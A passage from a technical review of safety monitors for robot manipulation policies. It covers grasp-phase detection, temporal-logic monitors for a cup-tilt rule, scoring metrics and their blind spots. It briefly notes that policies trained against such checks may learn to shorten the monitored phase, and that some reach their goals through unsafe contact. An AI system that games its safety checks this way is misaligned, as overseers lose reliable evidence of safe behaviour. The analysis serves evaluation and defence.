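A detector that uses distance can get the same effect with two thresholds. *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body* (2026) detects contact in recordings of human hands. One of its tests marks the start of contact when a fingertip comes within 8 mm of the object, and the end only when the fingertip is more than 20 mm away. With a single threshold, measurement noise would switch the signal on and off repeatedly. *Whole-Body Proprioceptive Morphing* (2025) uses an even looser condition for the start, the first moment when any one of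 a gripper's four fingers bends sharply, so a single finger nudging the cup would start the phase.

The phase can also start during the approach. SafeManip already detects approaches for another rule, which requires a clear path to the object. It counts an approach once the gripper is within 5 cm of an object and has been getting closer for ten frames. At 10 cm/s, this happens half a second before contact, which is twice the grasp detector's delay. But a limit on the gripper's angle would then apply over the last 5 cm and might stop the gripper from getting past the bottle. The limit would also apply whenever the robot reached for the cup and then turned away.

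A more precise prediction of contact would shorten this restriction. *RoboPace* (2026), which slows a robot down near contact, trains a predictor to estimate the time until contact from wrist-camera images. At the moment of contact, the estimate was off by an average of 0.027 s over 1,540 contacts in held-out recordings. At 60° per second, that error corresponds to 1.6° of rotation. The estimate also stays near zero while the hand holds an object, so the same signal can be used to detect the carrying phase. *MagicGripper* (2025) uses sensing built into the gripper to detect a nearby object 10 to 15 time steps before contact.

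Two predictors of grasp failure are not accurate enough to justify leaving the rule off when a grasp looks likely to fail. *ContactGuard* (2026) predicts failed grasps on a physical robot before contact, so that the robot can stop. In its cup task, it caught 22 of 25 failures and wrongly stopped 2 of 25 good grasps. In its box task, it caught all 22 failures but wrongly stopped 7 of 28 good grasps. If the same predictor controlled the cup rule, each such error would leave the rule off during a real carry. *Contact-Free Grasp Stability Prediction with In-Hand Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2026) predicts grasp outcomes from distance sensors in the gripper, with 86.0% accuracy on three unfamiliar objects, including a mug.

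### Sensors on a physical robot

A physical robot has no list of contacts. The monitor that Peng and colleagues used needs data from the simulator, so when they repeated some of their tasks on a real arm, the operator judged each run by eye.

The gripper's opening is a simple substitute for force readings, which drift. *DISF* (2025) tests a grasp after the lift by telling the gripper to close again, and counts the grasp as successful if the fingers are still more than 3 mm apart one second later. This works well for scoring finished grasps, but it is too slow to start the cup rule, since a wrist turning at 60° per second would turn 60° during the wait. It could also miss a cup held by its rim if the wall is thinner than 3 mm.

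Motor current rises when the fingers press on something. The roller gripper's program detects contact when the current stays above a threshold for a set time, and the threshold differs from object to object. As in the simulator, engineers must therefore choose between noise and delay. In some mechanisms, current can be used to detect only the start of a grasp. *Stable In-hand Manipulation for a Lightweight Four-motor Prosthetic Hand* (2026) describes fingers whose motor current jumps at first contact but does not stay high while they hold their position, so it cannot be used to monitor the hold.

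Such a detector needs a second signal to keep the phase active. In *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body*, fingertip measurements can fail while a person carries an object in the air, so the method also checks whether the object moves rigidly with the palm. This check can extend a contact that touch has already established, but it cannot start one. On a robot, the same restriction would prevent an object that happened to move alongside the gripper from triggering the rule.

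A force sensor in the wrist can detect when the cup leaves the table, which finger contact alone doesn't show. The water in the example cup weighs about 0.4 kg, so the load on the wrist rises during the lift by about 4 N plus the weight of the cup. The reading also changes when the arm accelerates, rising by about a fifth at 2 m/s² upward, so the threshold needs some margin.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) found that force data reveal much more than images about why a grasp failed. A classifier identified the cause with 98.6% accuracy from wrist force, gripper opening, gripper force and signs of slip. However, diagnosing a failed grasp is easier than finding the exact moment when a hold begins. *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026) found a similar advantage for touch during a task. A policy with only camera input often detected a poor grasp when the lift failed, by which point a full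 cup may already have spilled. A policy with touch sensors detected weak or uneven contact and adjusted its grip before lifting.

### How quickly touch sensors detect slip

Slip detectors show how fast touch sensing can be. *SlipSense* (2026) samples its sensors 240 times a second and reports detection delays at five slip speeds. The last column below gives the distance the object moved during the longest delay, calculated by multiplying that delay by the speed.

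| Slip speed | Median delay | Longest delay | Movement during the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/s | 13 ms | 442 ms | 0.9 mm |
| 5 mm/s | 13 ms | 163 ms | 0.8 mm |
| 10 mm/s | 4 ms | 113 ms | 1.1 mm |
| 15 mm/s | 10 ms | 146 ms | 2.2 mm |
| 18 mm/s | 4 ms | 83 ms | 1.5 mm |

The longest delays mostly occur when the object is barely moving, and in these tests it never slid much more than 2 mm before detection.

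Engineers need to measure the delay on the complete robot, because a fast sensor doesn't guarantee a fast response. *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (2026) reports that its detector took about 20 ms in controlled trials. In the full deployed system, the sensor data arrived in batches and the total delay grew to between 100 and 400 ms. A wrist turning at 60° per second would turn about 1° in 20 ms, but between 6° and 24° in 100 to 400 ms.

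Slip detectors can also miss an object rotating between the fingers, which is the kind of slip that matters most for a cup because the cup can spill while the gripper stays level. *FORTE* (2025) tested touch-sensing fingers in 310 grasping trials and reported no false alarms. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 0.91, so it missed about one slip in six. In 20 trials with raw eggs and apples, it missed three slips, and each time the object rolled out of the side of the gripper.

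### Cameras and vision-language models

Most robots that run VLA policies already have cameras, but camera images are less reliable evidence of a grasp. *Sim2Real Transfer for Vision-Based Grasp Verification* (2025) trained a classifier to check whether a gripper holds an object and tested it on real images. The classifier recognised 74.7% of empty grippers, but only 67.8% of its reports of an empty gripper were correct. In almost a third of those reports, the gripper was holding something, which is the dangerous error for the cup rule.

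Cameras can do much better in a narrow setting. *Vision-Based Early Fault Diagnosis and Self-Recovery for Strawberry Harvesting Robots* (2026) reports precision and recall of 1.00 for a classifier that distinguishes normal grasps from empty and mistaken ones, though it only has to recognise strawberries in one type of gripper. Such results may not hold if the camera position changes. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, one classifier's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 60.5% at unfamiliar camera angles because it had learned where a container usually appeared in the image.

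A general vision-language model might remove the need to train a classifier for each object. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested eleven such models by giving them simulated images from two cameras and asking which object, if any, the robot was grasping. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was right 74.2% of the time. The next best model scored 51.2%, and the other nine, including GPT-5.5 at 46.0%, scored below 50%.

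The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Tabbara and colleagues flag models that answered "none" in at least 80% of the frames in which the robot was holding something. A detector with that bias would keep the cup rule switched off during most of the carry. Their own safety filter, which uses the image and language network of a VLA policy, took about 42 ms per step to encode its inputs, out of the 50 ms available at 20 steps per second. A model that also has to write out an answer would probably need to run less often, which adds delay.

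### Phase estimates from inside the policy

A learned policy may already represent whether it is holding something. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) tests this with probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. It trains them on each of 33 layers of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA policy, to recover statements such as "the bowl is grasped". A probe needs no extra sensor, but it can inherit the policy's mistakes. If the policy wrongly represents the gripper as empty, the probe may switch off the rule just when the policy is most likely to turn the wrist.

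Some policies estimate the phase as part of their control. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) trains a policy that inserts a peg into a hole and chooses at each step whether to control position or force. The policy used force control in 84% of steps with contact and 2.9% of steps without it. If this choice were used to detect contact, it would miss about one contact step in six. However, the policy may sometimes have detected contact and still used position control.

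*FR-VLA* (2026) predicts the phase explicitly and scores its predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for contact and for free motion. Averaging the two rates prevents a policy from scoring well just by predicting the more common phase. The metric also counts the approach as free motion, so warning of contact early does not improve the score.

A detector can have high balanced accuracy and still be dangerously late. Suppose a run lasts ten seconds and the robot holds the cup for five of them. A detector that recognizes the hold 0.25 s late and makes no other error is right for 95% of the hold and 100% of the remaining time, so its balanced accuracy is 97.5%. In that 0.25 s, the wrist can rotate through the entire 15° that the cup rule allows. Tests of a detector for this rule should therefore also measure how late it detects the start of each phase, including the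 worst cases.

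## Checking recorded rollouts and scoring them

Once *held*, *level* and *released* are known at every step, a program can check whether a recording breaks the cup rule. It converts the formula into a small state machine that processes the recording once, from start to finish. Comparing policies fairly across thousands of recordings is harder, because a policy that never picks up the cup never breaks the rule.

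### From formula to monitor

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and uses its current state and that symbol to determine its next state. For a rollout, each symbol is the set of predicates that are true at one step. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, and free software can do the translation, such as LTLf2DFA, which Huang and colleagues use, or Spot, which Peng and colleagues use. Checking then takes one table lookup per step. The checker doesn't need to store earlier steps, because the current state holds everything about them that can still affect the result.

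The automaton for the weak-until cup rule, G(*held* → (*level* W *released*)), needs three states. It starts in *waiting*.

| Current state | Predicates at the next step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | *held* is false or *released* is true | waiting |
| waiting | *held* and *level* are true, *released* is false | carrying |
| waiting | *held* is true, *level* and *released* are false | violated |
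| carrying | *released* is true | waiting |
| carrying | *level* is true, *released* is false | carrying |
| carrying | *level* and *released* are both false | violated |
| violated | any | violated |

In the earlier recording of a cup that slips out of the gripper and tips over, the monitor's states are waiting, carrying, carrying and violated. The gripper no longer holds the cup at the last step, but *held* has no effect in the carrying state. The monitor leaves that state only when the cup is safely down or has tilted too far.

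A recording satisfies the rule if it ends in the waiting or carrying state. Under strict until, it would have to end in waiting. No transition leaves the violated state, because nothing the robot does later can make the formula true again.

### Counting repeated violations

If a monitor stays in the violated state permanently, its verdict is correct, but its output is the same for a brief tilt as for a cup held sideways all the way across the table, and it can't register a second tilt. Huang and colleagues therefore pair each of their 20 formulas with a recovery formula, which describes when checking can resume. When the monitor reaches the violated state, their program records the violation and starts checking for recovery. After recovery, it resets the monitor to its starting state. For their rule about unstable holds, recovery means that the object moves rigidly with the gripper again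 or that the fingers have lost contact with it.

A natural recovery condition is that the cup is level again or has been released. The table compares monitors with and without re-arming.

| Step | What happens | *held* | *level* | *released* | Without re-arming | With re-arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the arm reaches for the cup | n | y | y | waiting | waiting |
| 1 | it lifts the cup | y | y | n | carrying | carrying |
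| 2 | the cup tilts to 20° | y | n | n | violated | violated |
| 3 | the cup stays tilted | y | n | n | violated | violated |
| 4 | the cup is level again | y | y | n | violated | carrying |
| 5 | the cup tilts again | y | n | n | violated | violated |
| 6 | the cup is level again | y | y | n | violated | carrying |
| 7 | the cup stands on the table | n | y | y | violated | waiting |

Without re-arming, the monitor records one violation, at step 2. With re-arming, it records two violations lasting three steps in total, or 0.15 s at 20 steps per second. The program resets the monitor at step 4 and runs it on that step again, which moves it straight to the carrying state. If the monitor stayed in the waiting state until the next step and the cup slipped at that step, *held* would already be false and the monitor would miss the fall.

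Re-arming doesn't undo the harm. Water that spilled at step 2 is still on the floor at step 4, and by step 5 there may be little left to spill. The measured duration of a violation can also depend on how long the recording continues, because a cup that falls on its side and stays there never meets the recovery condition.

On their kitchen tasks, Huang and colleagues found repeat violations mainly in two categories. Runs that broke a collision rule broke it 3.1 to 4.5 times on average, and runs that broke the hygiene rule about raw food broke it 2.6 to 3.2 times. In most other categories the average was exactly one, so re-arming added information about duration but did not change the count.

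Peng and colleagues mark a run as unsafe at the first violation and don't re-arm the monitor afterward. They let the robot continue so that the program can judge separately whether it completes the task. They also record when the first violation happened, as a fraction of the time left after the robot first touched a relevant object. Their weakest policies typically broke a rule within the first 5% of that time. Stronger policies often got further into the task before breaking one.

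### Vacuous satisfaction

A recording in which the gripper never holds the cup stays in the waiting state, so it satisfies the rule vacuously. Engineers had already encountered this problem in model checking, where a program checks every possible run of a design, such as a computer chip, against a formula. Beer and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that a design can pass for an uninteresting reason. For example, "every request is followed by a response" is true of a chip that can never issue a request.

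Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to a wider class of formulas in 1999. The basic test is to replace part of the formula with the value that makes the whole formula hardest to satisfy. If the formula is still true, that part made no difference. For the cup rule, an engineer can replace *level* with "false":

G(*held* → (false W *released*))

Because *held* and *released* are never true together, this formula is true only if the gripper never holds the cup. A recording that satisfies both this formula and the original one has passed vacuously.

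In chip design, a vacuous pass usually points to a mistake in the design or the formula. In a robot rollout, it may only mean that the arm missed the cup. The problem comes when someone counts that run as evidence of safe carrying. Suppose two policies each attempt the cup task 100 times, with at most one pick-up and one violation per attempt:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the robot picks up the cup | 10 | 90 |
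| Runs in which it breaks the tilt rule | 5 | 18 |
| Violations per run | 5% | 18% |
| Violations per pick-up | 50% | 20% |

Policy A looks safer per run, but it tilts the cup too far in half of its carries.

A rule can also pass vacuously in every run of a benchmark. Six of the 20 rules that Huang and colleagues use never trigger in LIBERO, the simpler of their two sets of simulated tasks, because it has no raw food, taps or push buttons. Counting those six rules as passes would raise every policy's LIBERO score regardless of how the policy behaved.

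### Violations per triggered event

Huang and colleagues divide by the number of times a rule was put to the test. For each rule, they count triggered events N, violations V and time steps in violation U over all rollouts. They then report

violations per triggered event = V / N

time in violation per triggered event = U / N

For the cup rule, each pick-up is one triggered event. The eight-step recording above has N = 1, V = 2 and U = 3, so V / N is 2. Because the ratio can exceed one, it is not always a probability. In their results, only the hygiene rule has a ratio above one, with 1.15 to 1.96 violations per event, because a robot that has touched raw food can go on to touch several clean things. A rule that never triggers adds nothing to V or N.

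They also report trigger coverage, the number of rules that a rollout triggers divided by the number that human demonstrations of the same task trigger. A robot that stalls before reaching the cup has low coverage, which shows that its safety score is based on only a small part of the task.

The ratio also has a weakness: fumbling adds triggered events, which can lower it. Suppose two robots each make one attempt at the task and spill the cup. The first grasps and releases the cup five times without lifting it, then picks it up and spills it, so it has one violation in six events, or 17%. The second picks the cup up on its first grasp and spills it, so it has one violation in one event, or 100%.

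Data from Huang and colleagues show that such fumbling is common. Among tasks of similar complexity, failed runs trigger more events in total but fewer distinct rules than successful ones. Reporting violations per run alongside violations per event reveals this effect. In their study, both measures ranked the policies identically on each set of tasks, so fumbling did not change which policy looked safest.

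### Violations among runs that touch an object

Peng and colleagues use a simpler denominator. They call a run engaged once any part of the arm touches an object relevant to the task, and they calculate the violation rate among engaged runs only. Since a violation before the first touch doesn't count against the policy, the overall rate is a product:

violation rate = share of runs engaged × violation rate among engaged runs

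The tests covered π0.5, a VLA policy from Physical Intelligence, before and after fine-tuning (further training on demonstrations of the tasks at hand).

| π0.5 | Runs engaged | Violation rate among engaged runs | Violation rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.3% | 54.0% | 22.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 83.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

The rate among engaged runs fell by more than half, but the overall rate fell by less than five percentage points because the robot touched objects twice as often, which gave it more chances to break a rule. For π0, an earlier policy from the same company, the rate among engaged runs fell from 29.6% to 24.8%, while the overall rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%.

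Fine-tuning changed which tasks π0.5 engaged with, so even the violation rates among engaged runs are not directly comparable before and after. Clutter, one of the six task families, produced no violations, and its share of engaged runs rose from 12% to 29%. Excluding Clutter, the violation rate among engaged runs fell from 61% to 29%, based on the counts published by Peng and colleagues. That is still a large improvement, but the remaining risk in the other five families is higher than the pooled rate of 20.9%.

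Touching a container is also a much weaker test than carrying it. Of the 61 runs in which the fine-tuned π0.5 engaged with a task that required a lid, 50 neither completed the task nor broke a rule. In some of those runs, the robot may have done little more than nudge the container. For the cup rule, it is therefore better to divide by the number of pick-ups than by the number of runs with a touch.

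### How the two studies tested policies

| | Huang and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365 and 40 tabletop tasks from LIBERO | 200 household tasks, each in its original form and four altered versions |
| Policies | seven on LIBERO, five of them also on RoboCasa365 | four fine-tuned on these tasks and three used as released |
| Runs per policy | 2,500 on RoboCasa365 and 2,000 on LIBERO | 3,000 |
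| Rules | 20 general rules that apply wherever their triggers occur | a fixed set of rules for each type of task |
| What counts | every violation and its duration | the first violation in each run |

Peng and colleagues ran more than 23,000 rollouts, including those from some additional experiments. Each altered version of a task changes the target's colour, the wording of the instruction, the objects' positions or the surrounding room, but keeps the safety rules the same. The results below come from the original versions unless stated otherwise.

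A raw safety score can be misleading. The three policies used as released completed between 0% and 1.8% of the tasks, yet between 78% and 83% of their runs counted as safe. In half to four-fifths of those safe runs, the robot never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore emphasise the share of runs that are both successful and safe, which was close to zero for these three policies and between 7.5% and 29.8% for the four fine-tuned ones.

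### Success and safety

A robot can complete its task while violating a safety constraint. Peng and colleagues found a violation in 6% to 21% of the successful runs of fine-tuned policies, depending on the policy. Huang and colleagues also found violations in every policy's successful runs, at rates of 0.007 to 0.041 per triggered event. The rates in failed runs were about 1.7 to 7 times as high.

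It is less clear whether more capable policies are safer overall. On LIBERO, the policies that completed more tasks had fewer violations per triggered event (correlation −0.99). On RoboCasa365, the correlation was +0.66, which would mean that more capable policies were less safe. But this figure comes from only five policies and is not statistically significant, since a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance more than one time in five if capability and safety were unrelated.

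Huang and colleagues conclude that the most capable policies can be the least safe on complex tasks. The five data points from RoboCasa365 are too few to establish that trend, though they give no sign that greater capability made the policies safer. The LIBERO result is much stronger statistically, but it covers only seven policies and short tasks. The violations within successful runs are better evidence for treating success and safety separately, because they don't depend on a trend across a few policies.

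In RoboCasa365, the share of runs with at least one violation rose from 12% for single-action tasks to 60% for the longest tasks. Some increase is expected because longer tasks offer more chances to make a mistake. But violations per triggered event also rose, from about 0.03 to about 0.075, so the policies handled each event less reliably. Length may not be the only cause, since longer tasks also involve different activities. LIBERO has no comparably long tasks, and its share of runs with a violation stayed below 11%.

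Unusually, in the food serving and plating tasks, successful runs had more violations per triggered event (about 0.10) than runs overall (about 0.06). Huang and colleagues interpret this as robots reaching the goal through unsafe contact. Selecting policies by success rate alone would favour this behaviour.

### Separating phase-dependent rules from the rest

Most of these figures combine phase-dependent rules with rules that apply all the time, such as collision rules. In RoboCasa365, a typical run triggered the collision rule 8 to 19 times but the rule about releasing objects only about twice. The pooled score divides total violations by total triggered events, so the most frequently triggered rules dominate it.

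Huang and colleagues show the effect in a separate test of three versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 policy that differ only in their training. Collisions and checks at the start of an action accounted for 88% of all triggered events. The pooled rate barely differed between versions, at 0.049 to 0.055 violations per event. But the violation rate for grasp stability, a phase-dependent rule, fell from 0.044 to 0.025, while the violation rate for the rule that transferred food or liquid must stay inside its container rose from 0.038 to 0.082.

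The hygiene rule, another of their phase-dependent rules, is of little use for judging the policies. Many tasks begin with raw food already touching a board or plate, so a robot can break the rule even if it does exactly what the human demonstrator did. Huang and colleagues attribute this result to the tasks rather than to failures of the policies.

The table groups the results from Peng and colleagues by task family and adds up their published counts for the four fine-tuned policies. Only the Lid and Jar tasks have ordering rules.

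| Task family | Engaged runs | Engaged runs with a violation | Successful runs | Successful runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid | 267 | 39 (15%) | 34 | 22 (65%) |
| Jar | 286 | 141 (49%) | 49 | 17 (35%) |
| Clutter | 610 | 0 | 395 | 0 |
| Cabinet, Stack and Dusty | 968 | 460 (48%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |

Clutter accounts for 395 of the 558 successful runs and none of the violations, so the pooled figures for violations in successful runs are low. In the Lid tasks, almost two-thirds of the 34 successful runs broke a rule, though the exact percentage is uncertain with so few runs. The Lid specification also forbids dropping the container to the floor, but a robot that did so would be unlikely to finish the task, so most of these violations probably happened because the container left the table before the lid was on.

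The Jar figures are harder to interpret because the task has two requirements and the published counts don't show which one the robot broke. The jar must stay upright throughout the run, and it must stay on the table until it is closed. SmolVLA, the weakest of the four fine-tuned policies, accounts for 51 of the 141 violations. Half of its violations came within the first 5% of the time after first contact, so in many of them the arm may have knocked the jar over rather than lifted it while it was open.

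Clutter contains the tasks most similar to carrying a cup of water. In 26 of its 55 tasks, the robot moves a container of liquid that must stay within 15° of upright. Peng and colleagues recorded no violations in the 5,775 simulated Clutter runs in their main evaluation, including the altered versions. The policies may have kept every container level, but a monitor that failed to detect violations would give the same result. When a person judged runs on a physical robot, some of the same policies committed violations in a Clutter task.

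### Checking the monitor against human judgement

Huang and colleagues also ran their monitors on human demonstrations, which should contain few violations. In RoboCasa365, the violation rate was 0.73% for the demonstrations and 6.6% for the learned policies. In LIBERO, the rates were 0.10% and 0.8%. Monitors that raised alarms at random would not produce such a difference.

The human reviewer confirmed all 81 violations that the monitors flagged in the two sets of demonstrations. This is strong evidence that the monitors rarely raise false alarms on human demonstrations. But the reviewer could see the monitor's verdict and a timeline of its predicates beside the video, which may have made them more inclined to agree than someone who saw only the video.

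The evidence about missed violations is much weaker. The reviewer checked only 19 cases that the monitor had marked as satisfied, and agreed with the monitor on all of them. If those cases were a random sample and 15% of all satisfied verdicts were wrong, the reviewer would still have had about a 5% chance of finding no errors (0.85^19 ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%.

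Even a much lower error rate would matter, because satisfied verdicts outnumber flagged violations by about 136 to 1 in the RoboCasa365 demonstrations. If only 1% of the satisfied verdicts were wrong, the monitors would have missed more violations than they flagged. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, a reviewer would have to check about 300 randomly chosen satisfied verdicts and find no mistakes.

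The audit also covered only successful human demonstrations. Learned policies fumble, drop objects and make partial grasps far more often, and a phase detector is most likely to be wrong in these situations. A team that wants to rely on the cup monitor would therefore need to review a random sample of its own policy's runs, including runs in which the monitor never detected a pick-up.

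## Violations that a phase-dependent check does not see

A monitor can evaluate the cup rule correctly and still pass a run in which the robot spills water on the floor. The formula G(*held* → (*level* W *released*)) restricts nothing before the grasp or after the set-down, so a spill at those times does not violate it, although the rule's author intended to keep the water in the cup. Such gaps remain even if the phase detector has no delay and the robot does pick up the cup, so that the pass is not vacuous. They matter more once a policy trains against the check, because it may learn to shorten the phase.

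Most motion outside the constrained phase needs no rule because it can neither disturb the cup nor interfere with the next phase. An empty gripper that rolls over in free air, well away from the cup, cannot spill anything. But the same roll can cause a spill if the elbow sweeps across the table as the wrist turns, or if the wrist ends up in a position from which the arm cannot carry the cup level.

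Applying the gripper's tilt limit throughout the task would still miss some violations, because a forearm can push a cup over while the gripper stays level. A limit on the cup's own tilt works better because it leaves the empty gripper free to tilt. Peng and colleagues apply such a limit from the first step to the last, so a forearm that tips a container of liquid past 15° breaks the rule even though the gripper is empty. For tasks that involve pouring, the limit must still depend on the phase.

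### Before the grasp

Robots sometimes knock things over before they grasp anything. In some runs of Peng and colleagues' drawer task, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 policy knocked an object over and then completed the task by opening the drawer, both in simulation and on a physical arm. A rule that started at the grasp would not apply to the knock, but theirs does because it covers the whole run.

SafeManip's general collision rule does not fill this gap, because it would often miss a knocked cup. Huang and colleagues permit contact between the robot and any object it has to manipulate, since every grasp involves such contact. The rule therefore allows the forearm to topple the cup, just as it allows the fingers to close on it. It also ignores contact between two objects when the robot holds neither, so if the arm pushed a bottle into the cup, the rule would not count the collision between them.

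Even forbidden contacts count as violations only if they last more than 20 consecutive frames, or just over a second, so the check misses quick knocks. Huang and colleagues chose this tolerance to let brief grazes pass, and it matches the 90th percentile of the contact durations they measured. Shorter tolerances agreed equally well with their 100 human-checked cases. But 81 of those were violations, so the sample provides little evidence about the false alarms that a shorter tolerance might add.

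As the gripper approaches an object, SafeManip also checks that the path is clear and the object is stable. A rolling cup fails this check, but one lying still on its side can pass. These conclusions, like those about SafeManip below, follow from the definitions in the paper's appendix, and anyone relying on them should test them against the released code.

A bad grasp can cause a violation much later. Suppose the fingers close on the cup while one of the wrist joints is near its limit. The cup is level, so the phase begins without a violation, but three seconds later the wrist reaches its limit and the arm can continue towards the tray only by leaning the cup. The monitor reports the lean but not the grasp that caused it. Kim and colleagues describe such delayed effects in long tasks, where an early error stays dormant until a later interaction with an object exposes it.

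A policy that stops instead of tilting the cup satisfies the weak-until formula, but leaves the robot stuck with a full cup it cannot deliver. Kim and colleagues count unrecoverable task states as safety failures, even if nothing has spilled yet.

An entry rule can catch both outcomes at the grasp:

G((¬*held* ∧ X *held*) → X(*upright* ∧ *reachable*))

The left side picks out the step just before the hold begins. *Upright* means the cup's tilt is within the limit at that step, and *reachable* means a motion planner can find a level path from the arm's current joint angles to the tray. Checking *reachable* takes more computation than reading a sensor. It can also raise false alarms, because the planner may run out of time before it finds a path that exists.

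### During the carry

Even while a rule applies, it may measure the wrong quantity. The readable version of SafeManip's grasp stability rule gives the example "do not drop or tilt a slippery bottle". The program that runs tests whether the bottle moves relative to the gripper. If R(t) is the bottle's pose as measured from the gripper at frame t, then

slip(t) = difference between R(t) and R(t − 1)

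When the gripper and the bottle turn over together, R doesn't change, so the slip is zero and the upside-down bottle passes.

The test is also loose for a bottle that does turn between the fingers. It allows up to 0.03 m of movement and 0.3 radians (about 17°) of rotation per frame, which at 20 frames per second is 0.6 m/s and about 344° per second. A cup that rotates in the grip at 90° per second turns only 4.5° per frame, so it passes every comparison, yet it exceeds its 15° tilt limit after a sixth of a second and is on its side after one second. A cup could also slide 10 cm through the fingers in a fifth of a second, at 0.5 m/s, without failing the test.

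Huang and colleagues renew the reference at every frame because objects often shift slightly as the fingers tighten, and a check against a fixed reference would keep flagging one harmless shift for the rest of the carry. But a rule for a full cup also needs the accumulated rotation, which a second comparison, against the pose at the start of the grasp, would provide. The limit for this comparison would have to be well below 0.3 radians (17°), because that is already more than the example cup's whole allowance.

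SafeManip contains a stricter version, which it uses when the program has no earlier pose to compare with. This version checks the object's speed relative to the gripper against limits of 0.05 m/s and 0.25 radians per second, which are 12 and 24 times tighter than those implied by the normal test. A slow slip could still cause a spill, but the object would take at least a second to turn 15° in the gripper.

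Other SafeManip rules may catch an overturned container, depending on its contents. If a robot tips vegetables out of a bowl, the program detects that tracked objects have left a container the robot still holds, regardless of the container's tilt. It then checks where they are going. Solid food needs a suitable receiving object, so tipping it onto a bare counter should fail the check. The rule would miss water poured from a cup unless the simulator represents the water as tracked contents. SafeManip does use a 15° upright limit, but only to check whether a container is ready for twisting or for a coffee machine.

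A perfect measurement of the cup's tilt would still miss spills caused by acceleration. The relevant angle is the one between the cup's axis and the direction perpendicular to the water surface:

effective tilt = angle between **u** and (**a** + g**z**)

Here **u** points from the cup's base to its rim, **a** is the cup's acceleration, g is 9.81 m/s² and **z** points up. When the cup stands still, the effective tilt equals the ordinary tilt. Suppose the cup leans back 10° while the arm accelerates forward at 4 m/s². The water surface slopes by about 22°, so the effective tilt is about 32°. The example cup spills because this exceeds its 26.6° limit, but *level* remains true because the cup's ordinary tilt is only 10°. The formula ignores sloshing, which can make the spill worse.

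### When the hold ends

The weak-until formula detects when a dropped cup falls over, which the plain implication misses, but it does not detect every dropped cup. If the fingers open 10 cm above the table, the cup lands after about 0.14 s at 1.4 m/s. It may land upright and still splash water over the rim. *Level* is then true throughout the fall, *released* becomes true on landing, and the formula is satisfied.

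A separate exit rule covers this case. If *supported* means that the cup rests on a surface, the rule is

G((*held* ∧ X ¬*held*) → *supported*)

At the last step of the hold, something other than the gripper must already support the cup. This rule should use the raw contact signal, because a quarter-second delay would let the cup land before the check. Using the raw signal means the rule needs an exception for brief gaps in contact, such as SafeManip's exception for an object that never separates from the gripper.

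SafeManip's release check accepts a deliberate release in mid-air. Its settling rule, which covers both accidental drops and deliberate releases, does not test whether the object is upright. A cup that the robot deliberately drops could therefore come to rest on its side and still satisfy the rules on holding, releasing and settling. SafeManip's placement check may still detect this. When the object isn't touching its intended support, the program looks for a surface within about 3 cm and requires that surface to suit the object's orientation. The appendix does not specify the verdict when the program finds no surface nearby.

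### After the set-down

Water on the table remains a hazard after the robot has put the cup down. It can spread to a laptop, or the arm can drag a cloth through it during the next task. The cup monitor has returned to its waiting state by then. A rule about the hazard itself has to remember the spill:

G(*wet* → (*stopped* W *wiped*))

*Wet* means that water has been outside the cup for at least half a second, a delay that gives the robot time to react. Once *wet* is true, the arm must stay still until someone wipes the table. This rule matches what Kim and colleagues call operational safety, which includes avoiding states where the robot can no longer justify continuing on its own.

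SafeManip's hygiene rule shows how a program can track a lasting hazard. When raw food touches a surface, the program marks a contaminated spot at the point of contact, and the spot moves with that surface. Contamination can pass from raw meat to a cutting board and from the board to a plate. It can also pass to the robot, which remains contaminated for the rest of the run even if it is no longer holding the meat.

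The program records a transfer only after more than 20 consecutive frames of contact, so a gripper that touches raw chicken for 0.9 s still counts as clean. This tolerance suppresses noise in the collision rule, but a brief touch may be enough to cause real contamination. An engineer who reuses a time limit from one rule in another should check that it suits the new hazard.

Some hazards appear only after the recording has ended. Peng and colleagues stop a run once the goal has been met for ten consecutive steps, which is half a second at 20 steps per second. If the goal is to place the cup on a tray, the recording can end before the hand has withdrawn. It would then miss the fingers catching the cup on their way out, or a cup left too close to the edge falling when the arm next bumps the table. Recording until the arm returns to its rest position would cover the withdrawal but make runs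 longer.

### A violation before first contact

The scoring can also hide a violation that the monitor has detected. Let t_viol be the step of the first violation and t_eng the step at which the arm first touches an object relevant to the task, with either set to ∞ if the event never happens. Peng and colleagues count a run as safe if

t_viol = ∞ or t_viol < t_eng

The second condition keeps a badly arranged scene from counting against the policy. If a jar topples at step 3 and the arm first touches anything at step 40, the policy probably did not cause the fall. But t_viol records only the first violation, so if the robot throws the cup on the floor at step 90, t_viol is still 3 and the run still counts as safe.

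Peng and colleagues report that every first violation in their experiments came after first contact, so this scoring rule did not affect their published results. They also check the starting scene against the safety predicates and rearrange the objects if it fails. The gap could matter if a team reuses the rule with less stable scenes, or on a physical robot without checking the starting scene.

If the monitors were restarted at first contact, the jar would still be lying on its side, so it would immediately violate the rule that it stay upright, and the violation would still be attributed to the policy. One solution is to discard runs in which a violation precedes contact and report how many were discarded. Another is to keep these runs but ignore only violations of the same rule by the same object, so that a dropped cup still counts as a violation even if the jar had already fallen.

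SafeManip's collision rule has a narrow exemption of this kind. If two bodies are already touching in the first frame, the program ignores that pair until they have separated for one frame. The rule applies to every other contact from the start.

### Finding gaps by injecting faults

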